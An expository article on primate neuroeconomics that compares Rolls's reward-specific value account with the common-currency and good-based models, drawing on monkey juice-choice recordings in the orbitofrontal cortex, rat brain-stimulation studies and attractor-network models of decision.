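# Common-currency and reward-specific value in the primate prefrontal cortex

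## How unlike rewards are compared, and what the rival claims mean

In a standard laboratory study of economic choice, a monkey sees two offers of juice on a screen, such as one drop of grape and three drops of apple, and moves its eyes to the one it wants to receive. The experimenter varies the amounts from trial to trial. The monkey takes the grape when the apple offer is small, takes the apple when that offer is large, and is inconsistent at amounts in between. Monkeys and people also make this sort of choice between things that have much less in common, such as food and warmth.

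Neuroscientists disagree about how the brain compares unlike rewards. In one account, the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's outer layer, converts every reward into an amount of a single abstract value, a common currency, and then compares the amounts. Edmund Rolls argues instead that each reward keeps its own representation, on a scale comparable with the others, until the decision.

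### Reading value from choices

An option's subjective value is what it is worth to the chooser. No instrument directly measures the subjective value of a drop of grape juice to a monkey. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) point out that any working measure of value needs a choice, because only a trade-off shows how much of one good the chooser will give up for another. For example, if a customer in an ice cream shop is indifferent between one scoop of chocolate and two of vanilla, the two offers have equal subjective value for that customer.

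Juice works the same way. Suppose a monkey takes one drop of juice A about as often as it takes three drops of juice B. Then

V(1 drop of A) = V(3 drops of B).

If value also grows in proportion to amount, one drop of A is worth three drops of B and two are worth six, so the monkey should prefer two drops of A to five of B. Using a drop of B as the unit is arbitrary; one could as well say that a drop of B is worth a third of a drop of A. The assumption of proportionality sometimes fails.

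Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, showed that monkeys do not always trade one juice for another at a fixed rate. Their monkeys chose between two bundles of the same two juices. In one test, the first bundle held 0.8 ml of blackcurrant and no grape, and the second held 0.3 ml of grape plus an amount of blackcurrant that the experimenters varied. One monkey chose the two equally often when the second held 0.3 ml of blackcurrant, so 0.3 ml of grape made up for the loss of 0.5 ml of blackcurrant. An indifference curve is a line through all the bundles that a monkey likes equally well. If each juice's value were proportional to its amount and the two values added, every curve would be straight. Some were, but others bent, which means that the exchange rate depended on how much of each juice the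 bundle already held.

The rate also shifts as the animal drinks. The same team discarded the trials that came after a monkey's choices showed it had had enough, which they did for 163 of the 694 neurons they recorded. A statement such as "A is worth 3 in units of B" therefore holds for one animal, in one state, over some range of amounts.

The method also assumes that preferences are consistent. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that a value function can describe someone's choices only if their preferences are transitive, meaning that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C. If they preferred C to A instead, no set of numbers could fit their choices. Where choices are consistent, the method also works for rewards other than juice. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cite an experiment by Watson and Platt in which male macaques gave up some juice to see pictures of female hindquarters,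 which allows a picture's value to be measured in juice.

Most investigators, according to Montague and Berns (2002) in *Neural Economics and the Biological Substrates of Valuation*, use "reward" to mean a stimulus that can act as a positive reinforcer, so that an animal will repeat an action that brings it. A punisher is a stimulus, such as an electric shock, that an animal will act to escape or avoid. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) observe in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* that the body has sensory receptors for light and sugar but none for reward, and that the value of a reward depends on what the individual needs. A scalar is a single number, and a vector is an ordered list of numbers. At the point of indifference, the second bundle above is the vector (0.3, 0.3), which lists its millilitres of blackcurrant and grape, and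 its subjective value is a scalar.

### A pattern in choices and a process that produces them

Indifference shows that a monkey behaves as if one drop of A were worth three of B, but not that anything inside the monkey represents the number 3. *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims* (Spurrett, 2014) bases a classification on this distinction. An "ultimate" currency is any single ranking of options with which an agent's behaviour is at least roughly consistent, and it is part of an observer's theory of the agent. A "proximal" currency is an organised set of states inside the agent that carry information about the values of options. The processes that select the agent's actions use that information. A conventional chess program has a proximal currency because it assigns a number to each position it examines and uses those numbers to choose its move.

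An animal can behave as if it ranks its options without representing their value. The giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* eats almost any animal matter it runs into, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but it does not eat its own eggs while laying them, because it releases a hormone during egg laying that inhibits the movement of its mouth. This behaviour serves the slug's reproduction, and an observer could describe it as ranking offspring above a meal, but no part of the slug represents the worth of an egg.

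Many economists are content to describe the pattern of choices. In their models people choose "as if" they were maximising utility, and Walasek and Brown (2023) explain in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that utility in this sense need not correspond to any mental state. Brain researchers usually want more than a description. In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) distinguishes a formal currency, which summarises preferences, from a mechanistic one, which the mind represents and which causes the choice. Sripada argues that a mechanistic currency exists, but accepts that this could prove false in some domains.

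The phrase "common currency" has been used on both sides of this distinction. A usual starting point is a 1975 paper by the animal behaviour researchers McFarland and Sibly on the "behavioural final common path". The idea is that hunger, thirst and fear all have to act through the same body, so these competing motives must converge somewhere on the way to action. *Pleasure the common currency* (Cabanac, 1992) took from that paper the need for a currency in which to rank priorities, and proposed pleasure, measured by choices in animals and by ratings in people. Biologists had by then given the phrase another sense. In 1986, McNamara and Houston used it to mean evolutionary fitness, which no animal needs to represent.

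Shizgal and Conover (1996) argued in *On the neural computation of utility* that orderly choice requires the utility of all competing resources to be represented on a single dimension somewhere in the brain, and they thought that an electrode could tap into it. Montague and Berns later wrote of an "internal currency" that lets an animal decide whether to chase new prey or keep eating its last kill. They looked for the conversion into this currency in the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain.

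Spurrett argues that these proposals are distinct ideas. Pleasure and motivation can diverge, as when mountaineers go to great trouble to do something that hurts. If pleasure and utility are each proposed as the quantity that drives choice, at most one of the proposals can be right.

### The brain areas and the instruments

The dispute over the prefrontal cortex concerns process, so it turns on measurements of the brain. Four areas come up again and again:

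- The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) lies above the eyes, and many of its neurons respond to how much a reward is worth. Its inputs, which *Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* lists, include the cortical area for taste and the amygdala.
- The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex, where human imaging most often finds value signals.
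- The anterior cingulate cortex runs along the inner face of each hemisphere; some of its neurons respond to how close or how likely a reward is, and researchers often connect it with the weighing of actions and their costs.
- The amygdala, a cluster of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe, contains neurons that come to respond to sights that predict something good or bad.

Stott and Redish (2015) write in *Representations of Value in the Brain* that some papers use OFC and vmPFC as synonyms. But Padoa-Schioppa and Cai stress that the orbital and medial regions connect to different parts of the brain and only sparsely to each other.

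Most of the monkey evidence comes from recording single neurons. A researcher lowers a fine electrode into the tissue and counts the electrical impulses that one cell fires each second. Work on people relies mainly on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the flow of oxygenated blood. fMRI measures this signal in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each hold several thousand neurons. *Economic risk coding by single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex* adds that the blood signal is too slow to follow the firing of individual cells.

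Suppose a voxel responds to both food and money, and more strongly the more each is worth. It may contain neurons that respond to both rewards, or separate sets of neurons for each. The average response could look the same in either case. Single-cell recording can distinguish the two possibilities, but only for the cells sampled, and the monkeys have usually had long training on the task. Imaging signals from the central OFC, a key region for this question, are also often weak or distorted, so Padoa-Schioppa and Cai advise caution when an imaging study finds nothing there.

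### Three claims in one vocabulary

If the monkey that values one drop of A as much as three drops of B is offered a choice between two drops of A and three drops of B, the offers are worth 6 and 3 in units of B. Its brain could handle this choice in at least three different ways.

The values may lie on a **common scale**, meaning that the brain represents them as comparable magnitudes, with the first offer about twice the second. These signals may or may not still be tied to particular juices.

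The brain may convert the values of different rewards into a **common currency**. One signal would then equal 6 for either two drops of juice A or six drops of juice B, and no one could tell from that signal alone which juice was on offer.

The brain may instead represent **reward-specific value**, with separate signals that each track the worth of only one reward. If the monkey drinks its fill of A, the signal for A should fall and the signal for B should stay the same.

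A common currency implies a common scale, but reward-specific signals can also share a scale. In a shop, price tags put bread and soap on one scale while staying attached to each item. The cash in the till is in the same units but carries no trace of what the customers bought. Reward-specific signals that share a scale are like the price tags, and a decision mechanism could compare them directly, 6 against 3, without first producing a signal stripped of its origin. If the signals don't share a scale, something has to rescale them before a comparison can work. Showing that the brain values juice and money on one scale therefore supports both the common-currency and reward-specific accounts, and doesn't help decide between them.

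The word "scalar" can mislead in a similar way. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues point out that any single neuron's output is a scalar, because its signal can only go up or down. This applies both to a cell that tracks the value of grape juice alone and to one that tracks the value of all rewards. Common-currency and reward-specific signals differ in which rewards change the cell's firing. The signals of a group of reward-specific cells together form a vector.

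Published papers often blur the claim that the brain uses a common currency with the claim that it uses a common scale. *The root of all value* (Levy and Glimcher, 2012) has "a neural common currency" in its subtitle, but its summary describes areas that encode values on a common scale. Stott and Redish define a common currency as a metric that lets one measure all things on the same scale, which would also cover reward-specific values expressed on a common scale. Rolls argues for reward-specific value, yet *Value, pleasure and choice in the ventral prefrontal cortex* (Grabenhorst and Rolls) also places different stimuli on "a common value scale". Sripada's more careful definition requires the overall worth of each option to be a magnitude on a single dimension, so a ranking alone would not qualify, but even this definition does not require the brain to lose track of which reward the worth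 belongs to.

A brain can also hold both kinds of signal, at different stages. Shizgal and Conover reached this view through experiments on rats. A rat could touch one spout for a squirt of sugar solution into its mouth, or another for a train of electrical pulses to the medial forebrain bundle. Rats find stimulation of this fibre tract intensely rewarding. The sugar drained out through a tube in the stomach, so the rat did not fill up. With sugar on offer, one rat passed up trains of 34 and 38 pulses that it worked for when there was no sugar. The rat was therefore weighing one reward against the other, not following a fixed rule such as "take the stimulation whenever it is strong enough". The values also added up. When the experimenters paired the sugar with a train of stimulation, the rival stimulation had to rise from 48 pulses to 68 before the rat gave up the pair.

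They then made rats short of sodium, which raised the value the rats placed on a salt solution but did not change the value of the stimulation. When the experimenters closed the stomach drain, rats took in about 30 ml of sugar solution in half an hour, a very large meal for a rat, and no longer preferred sugar plus stimulation to stimulation alone. The value of the stimulation again stayed the same. Shizgal and Conover reasoned that a need for salt must act at a stage where the brain still distinguishes salty from sweet, since otherwise it would make sugar more attractive as well. They proposed that the electrical pulses enter at a later stage, where the several dimensions of a natural reward have been combined into one.

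The competition and summation results are strong evidence for a common scale in the rat. The collapse into one dimension is a less secure inference, because Shizgal and Conover had not yet checked that a lack of salt leaves the value of sugar unchanged. Their results were also consistent with two wiring schemes. In one, the electrode excites the same neurons that relay the value of a taste. In the other, it excites separate neurons, and the two signals combine only on the way to the choice.

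Later work in primates points to a similar mixture. In the bundle experiment, some OFC neurons responded alike to differently composed bundles that the monkey liked equally, as a signal of overall value should, while other neurons in the same area tracked one juice. In humans, *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex* (Dang, Antono and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes value signals tied to one kind of reward from signals that generalise across kinds. *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, a study of how people value bundles of goods, starts from the idea that the brain values each item and then aggregates the results. If both kinds of signal exist, finding one of them somewhere in the frontal lobe cannot settle the argument with Rolls. That would take evidence about which signals the brain uses to decide, and whether those signals still carry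 the identity of the reward at that point.

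## The theoretical arguments for one value scale and for separate rewards

Rolls expects, independently of any recordings, that the brain still represents which reward was chosen after a decision, because the animal must then act and the right action depends on what it chose. The full argument is in *Emotion and reasoning in human decision-making* (Rolls, 2019), a discussion paper for economists. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa's model of economic choice puts more weight on the consistency of preferences, but the two theories are more similar than their terminology suggests.

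### Rolls's argument from the goals of action

Rolls thinks it is more efficient for genes to specify goals, such as food, warmth, social reputation and having children, than to specify particular movements in response to particular stimuli. Genes then only have to make certain stimuli rewarding or punishing, and the animal can learn whichever actions obtain the rewards where it lives. A neutral stimulus, such as the sight of a fruit, also becomes a goal once the animal has associated it with a rewarding taste.

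An action has to suit its goal. In Rolls's model, a decision ends with high activity in the neurons that represent the winning reward, so the systems that control movement receive information about the action's goal. If the brain had converted food and water into points before choosing, the selected goal would be "just a number of points", and the movement systems could not use it to determine whether to walk to the river or to the fruit tree. Converting everything into dollars would have the same drawback. Rolls treats an expected sum of money as one of the competing rewards, alongside tastes and social rewards, not as the unit that replaces them.

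If food always had a much higher value than other rewards, an animal would never drink or reproduce, and its genes would not survive. Rolls therefore suggests that natural selection favours genes that give different rewards roughly the same maximum value. Below that maximum, a reward's value changes with need. Hunger raises the value of food, and reward-specific satiety lowers the value of whatever the animal has just consumed. In *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, Rolls (2021) suggests that probably every type of reward shows such satiety and that no punisher does.

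A small taste of a reward can have the opposite, shorter-lived effect of raising its value, which the psychologist Donald Hebb called the salted nut phenomenon. Rolls explains why this is useful with the example of an animal that is about equally hungry and thirsty, and whose food and water are half a mile apart. The animal would waste a great deal of effort if it changed direction after every mouthful. The brief rise in value keeps it at one source for a while.

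Rolls proposes that the brain subtracts each reward's cost from its value before comparing the rewards. Suppose food is worth 8 to an animal and water 6, but reaching the food would cost 3 and reaching the water nothing. The net values are 5 and 6, so the animal should drink. If the brain chose the best reward first and considered costs afterwards, it would pick the food, find the cost too high, and have to start again with the next best reward. Rolls thinks this would take too long and be difficult to implement. In 2019, however, he wrote that the existence of such net-value signals was still to be discovered.

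He concludes from these steps that the rewards must be on a common scale but that the brain does not need to convert them into a common currency.

### How much the argument establishes

The argument gives good reason to think that the brain must have information about what it has chosen, but it does not show that the comparison itself has to use reward-specific signals. Suppose a monkey sees a grape offer on the left of the screen and an apple offer on the right. Its brain could convert each offer into a single value, 6 on the left and 3 on the right, and compare those. The answer "left" would be enough to direct the eyes, and the visual system would still represent the grape symbol there.

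Rolls holds that the areas that supply the OFC, such as the primary taste cortex, represent what a stimulus is whether or not the animal currently wants it. A decision mechanism could therefore get the reward's identity from those areas, provided that something linked each amount of value to the offer it came from. Reward-specific value signals need no such link, so they are simpler, but they are not the only possible solution.

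The step about maximum values also has a gap, because survival requires only that the ranges of the values overlap. If the value of food rose from 0 to 10 with hunger, and the value of water from 0 to 6 with thirst, an animal that was both starving and parched would eat first, then drink once eating had brought the value of food below 6.

Equal maxima would also not be enough to explain trade-offs, because they fix only the top of each scale. A monkey that treats one drop of juice A as worth three drops of juice B needs magnitudes that correspond lower on the scales too. Rolls adds that the exact value of each reward must enter the decision. That requirement, more than the evolutionary one, leads to the kind of common scale needed for choices between juices.

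### A change of word

Rolls and Grabenhorst (2008) wrote in *The orbitofrontal cortex and beyond* that the OFC provides "a representation of each specific reward in a common currency". Rolls later reused the sentence with a different ending. In his review *The orbitofrontal cortex and emotion in health and disease, including depression* (online 2017, print 2019), he wrote that the OFC represents the value of each reward "on the same scale, with no conversion to a common currency". The sentence has the same ending in the summary of *The Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Rolls, 2025).

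These sentences are less of a reversal than they seem on their own. Rolls and Grabenhorst explained in 2008 that by "common currency" they meant only that different rewards have about equal potency at their maximum, so that a few very strong rewards do not control behaviour all the time. They also wrote that the winner of the competition "is not a general reward", since a general reward could not direct a hungry person to food or a thirsty one to water. The later review repeats the 2008 explanation almost word for word, with "scale" in place of "currency". Rolls missed one instance, in the statement that satiety helps the rewards to compete "evenly in a common currency".

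In the discussion paper, published in February 2019, more than a year after that review went online, Rolls still allows that "we might speak of a common currency" in the sense of similar maximum values. He also calls reward minus cost a suitable "currency" for selecting behaviour. Subtracting a cost from a reward requires the two to share a unit, but the result is still the net value of one particular reward, so the subtraction doesn't remove the reward's identity.

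Rolls therefore kept the same view and changed only the term he used for it. In 2008 he already held that rewards keep separate representations on a common scale, so the phrase "common currency" in that year's abstract is not evidence that he once believed in a value signal that carries no information about which reward produced it.

### The good-based model

Padoa-Schioppa calls his account good-based because in it the brain compares goods rather than movements. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions*, illustrates the difference with a peach and a mango. In the good-based model, the brain compares the desirability of the two fruits, not the desirability of grasping each one.

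The model has three stages. The brain first computes a value for each good, independently of the other goods on offer. It computes this value at the time of the choice, from factors such as the kind and amount of juice and the animal's thirst, rather than looking up a stored one. It then compares the values, without regard to where the goods are or what movement would obtain them. The brain plans the action only after it has chosen a good. This order would let a monkey make the same choice whichever side each juice appears on.

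Some evidence that the brain chooses an option before it chooses an action comes from a region that helps to control eye movements. In *Sequential selection of economic good and action in medial frontal cortex* (Chen and Stuphorn, 2015), monkeys chose between gambles. Activity in the region first reflected which gamble the monkey had chosen, and about 100 milliseconds later it reflected the eye movement that would obtain that gamble.

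Action costs are awkward for the model because a cost such as effort belongs to a movement. The brain might combine values with costs among its motor plans, in which case it would be comparing actions rather than goods. Or it might treat the cost as another property of the good, like its amount, and combine everything in a non-spatial representation. Cai and Padoa-Schioppa (2019) set out both possibilities in *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* and, as the title indicates, favour the second. The second would also fit Rolls's theory, which requires each cost to be attached to its reward before the comparison starts.

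The independence of the values is what makes choices transitive. Suppose that a peach is worth 5 to someone, a mango 4 and a plum 3. This person takes the peach over the mango and the mango over the plum. In general, if

V(peach) > V(mango) and V(mango) > V(plum), then V(peach) > V(plum),

but only as long as each fruit has the same value in every comparison. Now suppose that the presence of a plum lowered the value of a peach to 2. The person would still take the peach over the mango and the mango over the plum, but would take the plum over the peach, and the preferences would run in a circle.

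Independence guarantees transitive values, but values can be transitive without it. If the plum had lowered the value of the peach only to 4, the order would have stayed the same. Noise in the comparison can also produce an occasional choice that violates transitivity, even when the values themselves are transitive.

Neuroeconomists call a neuron menu invariant if its coding of value does not depend on the alternatives. Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang write in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) have this property. Rolls accepts this but also cites evidence that some OFC signals are relative to the other rewards available. He suggests that different parts of the OFC represent absolute value, to keep choices consistent over the long run, and relative value, to make the choice at hand.

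Choices can be transitive without a common currency. The peach must have the same value in every comparison, but that value can still be represented as specific to peaches.

### Forty-five exchange rates or ten values

A brain could compare goods without assigning each one a value, by storing an exchange rate for every pair. For n goods there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten goods would need 45 exchange rates but only ten values, and a hundred goods would need 4,950 exchange rates but only 100 values.

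A single value scale reduces updating as well as storage. When an animal becomes thirsty, a brain with ten values has to change only the value of water, while a brain with 45 exchange rates has to change the nine that involve water. Adding an eleventh good would require one new value or ten new rates. Separately stored rates can also contradict each other. If one drop of A is worth two of B, and one drop of B is worth three of C, then one drop of A should be worth six of C, but the brain could have stored a rate of four. Rates calculated from values cannot conflict in this way, because each is the ratio of two values.

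Sripada mentions even simpler methods: habits, which repeat whatever action the animal has produced most often, and representations of rank, which record that one option is better than another but not by how much. A ranked list of ten fixed goods is as short as a list of ten values and just as consistent. It fails when amounts vary, because knowing that a monkey ranks A above B is not enough to determine whether it prefers one drop of A to four drops of B. A ranking also provides no way to subtract a cost. The case for representing magnitudes therefore depends on animals facing varying amounts and costs.

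Padoa-Schioppa also bases an argument for value on goods that share no measurable quality. Grape and apple juice differ in flavour, and he writes that there is no "parametric dimension" along which two flavours have scalar values. This implies that a chooser cannot compare the juices quality by quality and needs a subjective value for each. Piantadosi and Hayden (2015) reply in *Response* that most models of choice already assume a stage at which the brain represents each dimension of an option, including flavour, as a scalar. On their view, a chooser could give each flavour a number and compare the flavours without computing the overall value of each offer.

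None of these arguments favours a common currency over reward-specific value. Labelling ten values by reward does not add to their number or make them less consistent. The labels even help with updating the values, for the reason Shizgal and Conover gave about the need for salt.

A different kind of economy, in the number of neurons, does count against labels. *A neuronal theory of sequential economic choice* describes a "labelled line" code, in which a neuron's firing rate gives a value and the neuron's identity shows which option has that value. The paper objects that such a code forces the brain to duplicate its machinery. If each of ten rewards has its own value neurons, the brain needs ten populations of them. A single population of general value neurons could save neurons by evaluating the options one after another, but the brain would have to keep track of which option each value belonged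 to. How serious the duplication is depends on how many neurons a brain can spare, which the argument from numbers alone doesn't settle.

### How an attractor network chooses

Rolls's account of the comparison uses an attractor network, a network of neurons whose activity settles into one of a few stable patterns. Rolls and Grabenhorst describe a version for choices between rewards, in which the value of each reward drives a separate population of excitatory neurons. The neurons within a population excite one another through connections called recurrent collaterals. All the populations also excite inhibitory neurons, which limit firing in all the populations.

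With two rewards, A and B, a much simplified version is

change in r_A = −r_A + F(V_A + s·r_A − c·r_B + noise),

together with the same equation with A and B exchanged. Here r_A is the firing rate of the population for A and V_A is the value of A. The term s·r_A is the excitation that the population gives itself, and c·r_B is the inhibition that population B causes by way of the inhibitory neurons. F is a function that rises with its input and then levels off, because neurons cannot fire without limit.

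Suppose the values are 6 for A and 3 for B. Both populations begin firing at a low rate, but A receives more input and pulls ahead. Its higher firing excites it further and inhibits B more, so B fires less and inhibits A less. The small lead grows until A fires at a high rate and B has almost stopped, so graded inputs produce an all-or-nothing outcome.

The noise comes from the nearly random timing of the neurons' impulses. It will seldom change the outcome when the values are 6 and 3, but when they are 6 and 5.8, population B may happen to fire more at the start and win. Rolls thinks this is why a person can choose differently on two occasions given the same evidence. The winning population can also keep itself active after its input ends, so the network serves as a short-term memory of the goal while the animal selects and performs an action.

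An attractor network's inputs must be on a common scale, but they don't have to be reward-specific. The output shows which reward won because the modeller feeds the network a separate input for each reward. The same equations would work if V_A and V_B were plain amounts for the left and right offers, and the output would then be a side of the screen.

The inhibitory neurons may not preserve the identity of the rewards, even though the inputs and output of the comparison do. If a single pool of these neurons serves both populations, its firing reflects the total activity for A and B and carries no information about how much each reward contributed.

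Rolls places this process mainly in area 10, a part of the vmPFC. Rolls and Grabenhorst describe an imaging experiment in which people felt pleasant warmth, unpleasant cold and mixtures of the two on the hand. On some trials they rated how pleasant the sensation was, and on others they decided whether they would want it again. Activity in the OFC followed the ratings and did not change when people decided. Area 10 was more active during decisions than during ratings. This separates valuing from deciding, but people were deciding yes or no about one stimulus rather than choosing between different kinds of reward.

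A more specific test compares easy and difficult choices. When the better option wins, its value adds to the firing that the winning population already sustains, so an easy correct choice should produce a large imaging signal. When noise makes the worse option win, the winning population receives weak external input, so the signal should shrink as the choice gets easier. Rolls reports both patterns in area 10 when people chose the more pleasant of two odours or judged warmth. These results fit an attractor network in area 10, but they would also fit an area that received the outcome from elsewhere, along with a signal of how certain that outcome was.

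Rolls and Grabenhorst suggest that neighbouring areas with similar wiring might behave so differently because the balance between external input and recurrent connections varies. Firing should follow the size of the input where external input dominates, as it does in the OFC. When recurrent connections dominate, activity should instead settle into one pattern or another, producing a choice.

### Where the accounts really disagree

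In the good-based model, as Battista and colleagues describe it, the OFC contains three groups of neurons. Offer value neurons represent the values of individual options, chosen value neurons represent the value of the option the monkey picks, and the remaining neurons represent which good it picked. The values being compared still belong to particular goods, and one of the outputs identifies the chosen good. This is very close to what Rolls proposes, and he presents Padoa-Schioppa's experiments as an extension of his own discoveries about the OFC.

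Chosen value neurons are the only group that doesn't encode the identity of the reward, since they would fire at the same rate for 6 units of grape and 6 units of apple. Their existence doesn't contradict Rolls, who objects to converting rewards into a common currency "as part of the selection process". A signal for the chosen reward's value can exist alongside another for its identity. Rolls opposes the theory that rewards are converted before they compete, so that only their amounts are compared and not their identities, as in the internal currency of Montague and Berns.

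Rolls and Padoa-Schioppa disagree about which region makes the decision. Padoa-Schioppa and Conen (2017), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex*, propose that a circuit within the OFC makes it, and a later paper by Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) is titled *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*. Rolls proposes that the OFC supplies the values and area 10 compares them.

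His own texts do not keep strictly to that division. Cortical networks operate over a few millimetres, so the neurons for rewards that compete in one network must be close together. Rolls uses this to explain why so many rewards activate the medial OFC in brain scans. This is a good reply to anyone who takes the overlap as proof of a common currency, but it makes most sense if the rewards compete in the medial OFC itself. Rolls and Grabenhorst do say that rewards can be compared in the OFC through inhibition.

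When reward identity is lost is a separate question from where it is lost, and different timings predict different results. If values are converted to a common scale before the comparison, the neurons that supply the comparison should respond alike to one drop of juice A and three drops of juice B that the animal values equally, and stimulating them could not raise the value of A alone. If reward-specific values enter the comparison, stimulating the neurons for A should push choices towards A wherever it appears on the screen. If identity is lost only during the comparison, signals specific to each juice should appear first, and a signal of value alone should emerge as the animal settles on a choice.

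## Neurons recorded while monkeys choose between juices

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published recordings of 931 neurons in the OFC of monkeys choosing between two juices. Some neurons tracked the value of one particular juice. Others tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) described this second finding as "providing a common currency of comparison for the brain". But comparing two offers requires the values of both, and these neurons track only the value of the chosen one.

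### Three kinds of neuron

At the start of each trial, the monkey looked at a point in the centre of a screen for 1.5 seconds. Coloured squares then appeared to the left and right of it. Their colour showed the kind of juice and their number showed the amount. After another second or two the monkey could move its eyes to the side it preferred, and the juice followed 0.75 seconds later. The amounts and the sides changed unpredictably from trial to trial.

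The experimenters worked out the relative value of the two juices separately for each session and used it to interpret the neurons' firing in that session. In one session from *Choices, Values and Neurons* (Padoa Schioppa, 2010), a drop of water was worth 4.1 drops of a low-sugar Kool-Aid to the monkey.

To find out what a neuron encodes, the researchers average its firing over a time window, often half a second, for each combination of offers and choice. They then test how well a straight line fits these averages when plotted against each of many candidate quantities. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* (Onken, Xie and colleagues, 2019) lists ten candidates for a later set of recordings, including the value of each offer, the values of the chosen and rejected offers, the difference and ratio between those two values, the number of drops chosen, and the identity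 of the chosen juice.

Many of these quantities rise and fall together, so one neuron's firing can fit several of them. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad therefore looked for a small set of quantities that explained the whole population well. According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, offer value, chosen value and the identity of the chosen juice explained the population significantly better than alternatives such as the value of the rejected offer and the difference or sum of the two values.

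Suppose that one drop of juice A is worth three drops of juice B. In units of B, the three types of neuron would then follow these quantities:

| Offers | Usual choice | Offer value A neuron | Offer value B neuron | Chosen value neuron | Chosen juice neuron (for A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A or 2B | A | 3 | 2 | 3 | high |
| 1A or 3B | A and B equally often | 3 | 3 | 3 | high after A, low after B |
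| 1A or 4B | B | 3 | 4 | 4 | low |

The numbers are values, not firing rates. A real neuron fires at some baseline rate plus an amount roughly proportional to the value. Some neurons instead fire less as the value rises.

In the middle row, the monkey sometimes takes one drop of A and sometimes three drops of B. The chosen value neuron fires at the same rate either way, so its firing doesn't indicate which juice the monkey will get. That makes it a common-currency signal in the strict sense. The chosen juice neuron distinguishes the two outcomes, but it would respond the same way if both offers were doubled. The offer value A neuron carries reward-specific value, because it stays at 3 in every row even though the amount of B doubles and the monkey's choice changes.

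Padoa-Schioppa and his colleagues think the offer value neurons provide the input to the decision and the other two types reflect its outcome. If so, the brain compares reward-specific values, as Rolls argues, and a value signal that doesn't identify the juice appears only as the choice is made. The recordings make this order plausible but don't prove it. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory notes that a realistic network model with the same types of cell can choose between two options. But a neuron can follow an offer's value without contributing to the choice, so Ballesta and colleagues later stimulated the OFC electrically. Some critics also doubt that these signals represent value at all.

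To check whether a chosen value neuron follows the monkey's preferences or only the volume of liquid, researchers can plot its firing against the number of drops, separately for trials in which the monkey chose juice A and trials in which it chose juice B. If each drop of A adds three times as much firing as each drop of B, the neuron's exchange rate is 3. A neuron that followed volume would have a rate of 1. Padoa-Schioppa gives the example of a neuron with a rate of 3.0, recorded in a session in which the monkey's choices implied a rate of 3.2. The margin of error on the neuron's rate was ±1.4, so this match could be luck. He made the same comparison for 817 chosen value responses and concluded that the OFC represents subjective value linearly.

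### Juices rather than sides of the screen

In the 2006 recordings from the monkeys' OFC, a neuron that followed the offer value of apple juice fired equally whether the apple offer was on the left or the right of the screen, and chosen value neurons fired equally for leftward and rightward eye movements. The OFC was therefore not comparing a left value with a right value, which a brain could do to make these choices without labelling either value by juice.

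Another laboratory tested this by recording from the same part of the OFC. *Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* found no preference for particular locations, but 65% of the neurons in one monkey and 54% in the other responded differently to different juices. These percentages are generous because a neuron counted if it passed a 5% significance test in a 100-millisecond window that the researchers slid across the trial, which gave each neuron many chances to pass.

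Cai and Padoa-Schioppa used a stricter significance threshold (p < 0.001) in each of nine time windows. Of their 786 OFC neurons, the firing of 276 varied with the combination of offers and choice. Only 35 varied with the side on which juice A appeared, and 63 with the location of the target the monkey chose. Chance would produce about seven neurons in each test. The OFC therefore seems to contain a little information about location, but much less than about the goods.

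### The same value whatever the alternative

In 2008 Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported an experiment with three juices, offered in the pairs A and B, B and C, and C and A. They mixed the three pairs within each session and recorded 557 neurons over 124 sessions. If a neuron followed the value of C, they could compare its responses when the alternative was A and when it was B. Neurons typically responded the same way to a given amount of the juice whose value they followed, whichever alternative was offered. Padoa-Schioppa's model requires this property, called menu invariance.

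The three pairs also let the experimenters check the monkeys' choices by comparing the measured exchange rate between A and C with the rate implied by the other two pairs. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest that menu invariance in the OFC may explain why people's and animals' choices are usually transitive. But behavioural economists have designed choices in which people systematically violate transitivity, and Padoa-Schioppa and Cai leave open where menu invariance fails.

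Other tasks have produced signals that do depend on the alternative. Zhang, Xie and Yang (2022), in *Reward salience but not spatial attention dominates the value representation in the orbitofrontal cortex*, showed monkeys two pictures at a time. The monkeys had learned to associate each picture with an amount of juice, but their task was only to detect a change in brightness at one of the two positions. OFC neurons responded mainly to the more valuable picture and represented the other only weakly, even when the monkey was attending to it.

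Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, presented two options one after the other. When the second appeared, many OFC neurons encoded the difference in value between the two, a quantity that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad had rejected.

Neither result overturns the 2008 findings. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the monkeys were not choosing between the pictures, and the pictures signalled different amounts of juice, not different flavours. A monkey that sees its options one after the other must hold the first value in memory and can start comparing as soon as the second appears. But these results make it risky to assume that every OFC value signal is independent of the alternatives, because the best evidence for independence comes from simultaneous offers of different juices.

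### Whether the types are real

Assigning each neuron to the type that fits it best produces separate types even if the neurons form a continuum. Earlier researchers had looked for a gap between types by comparing how well two variables explained each response. If few responses fitted both variables about equally well, they took this gap as evidence of separate groups. Onken and colleagues used artificial data to show that this test can find a gap where none exists and can miss a real one.

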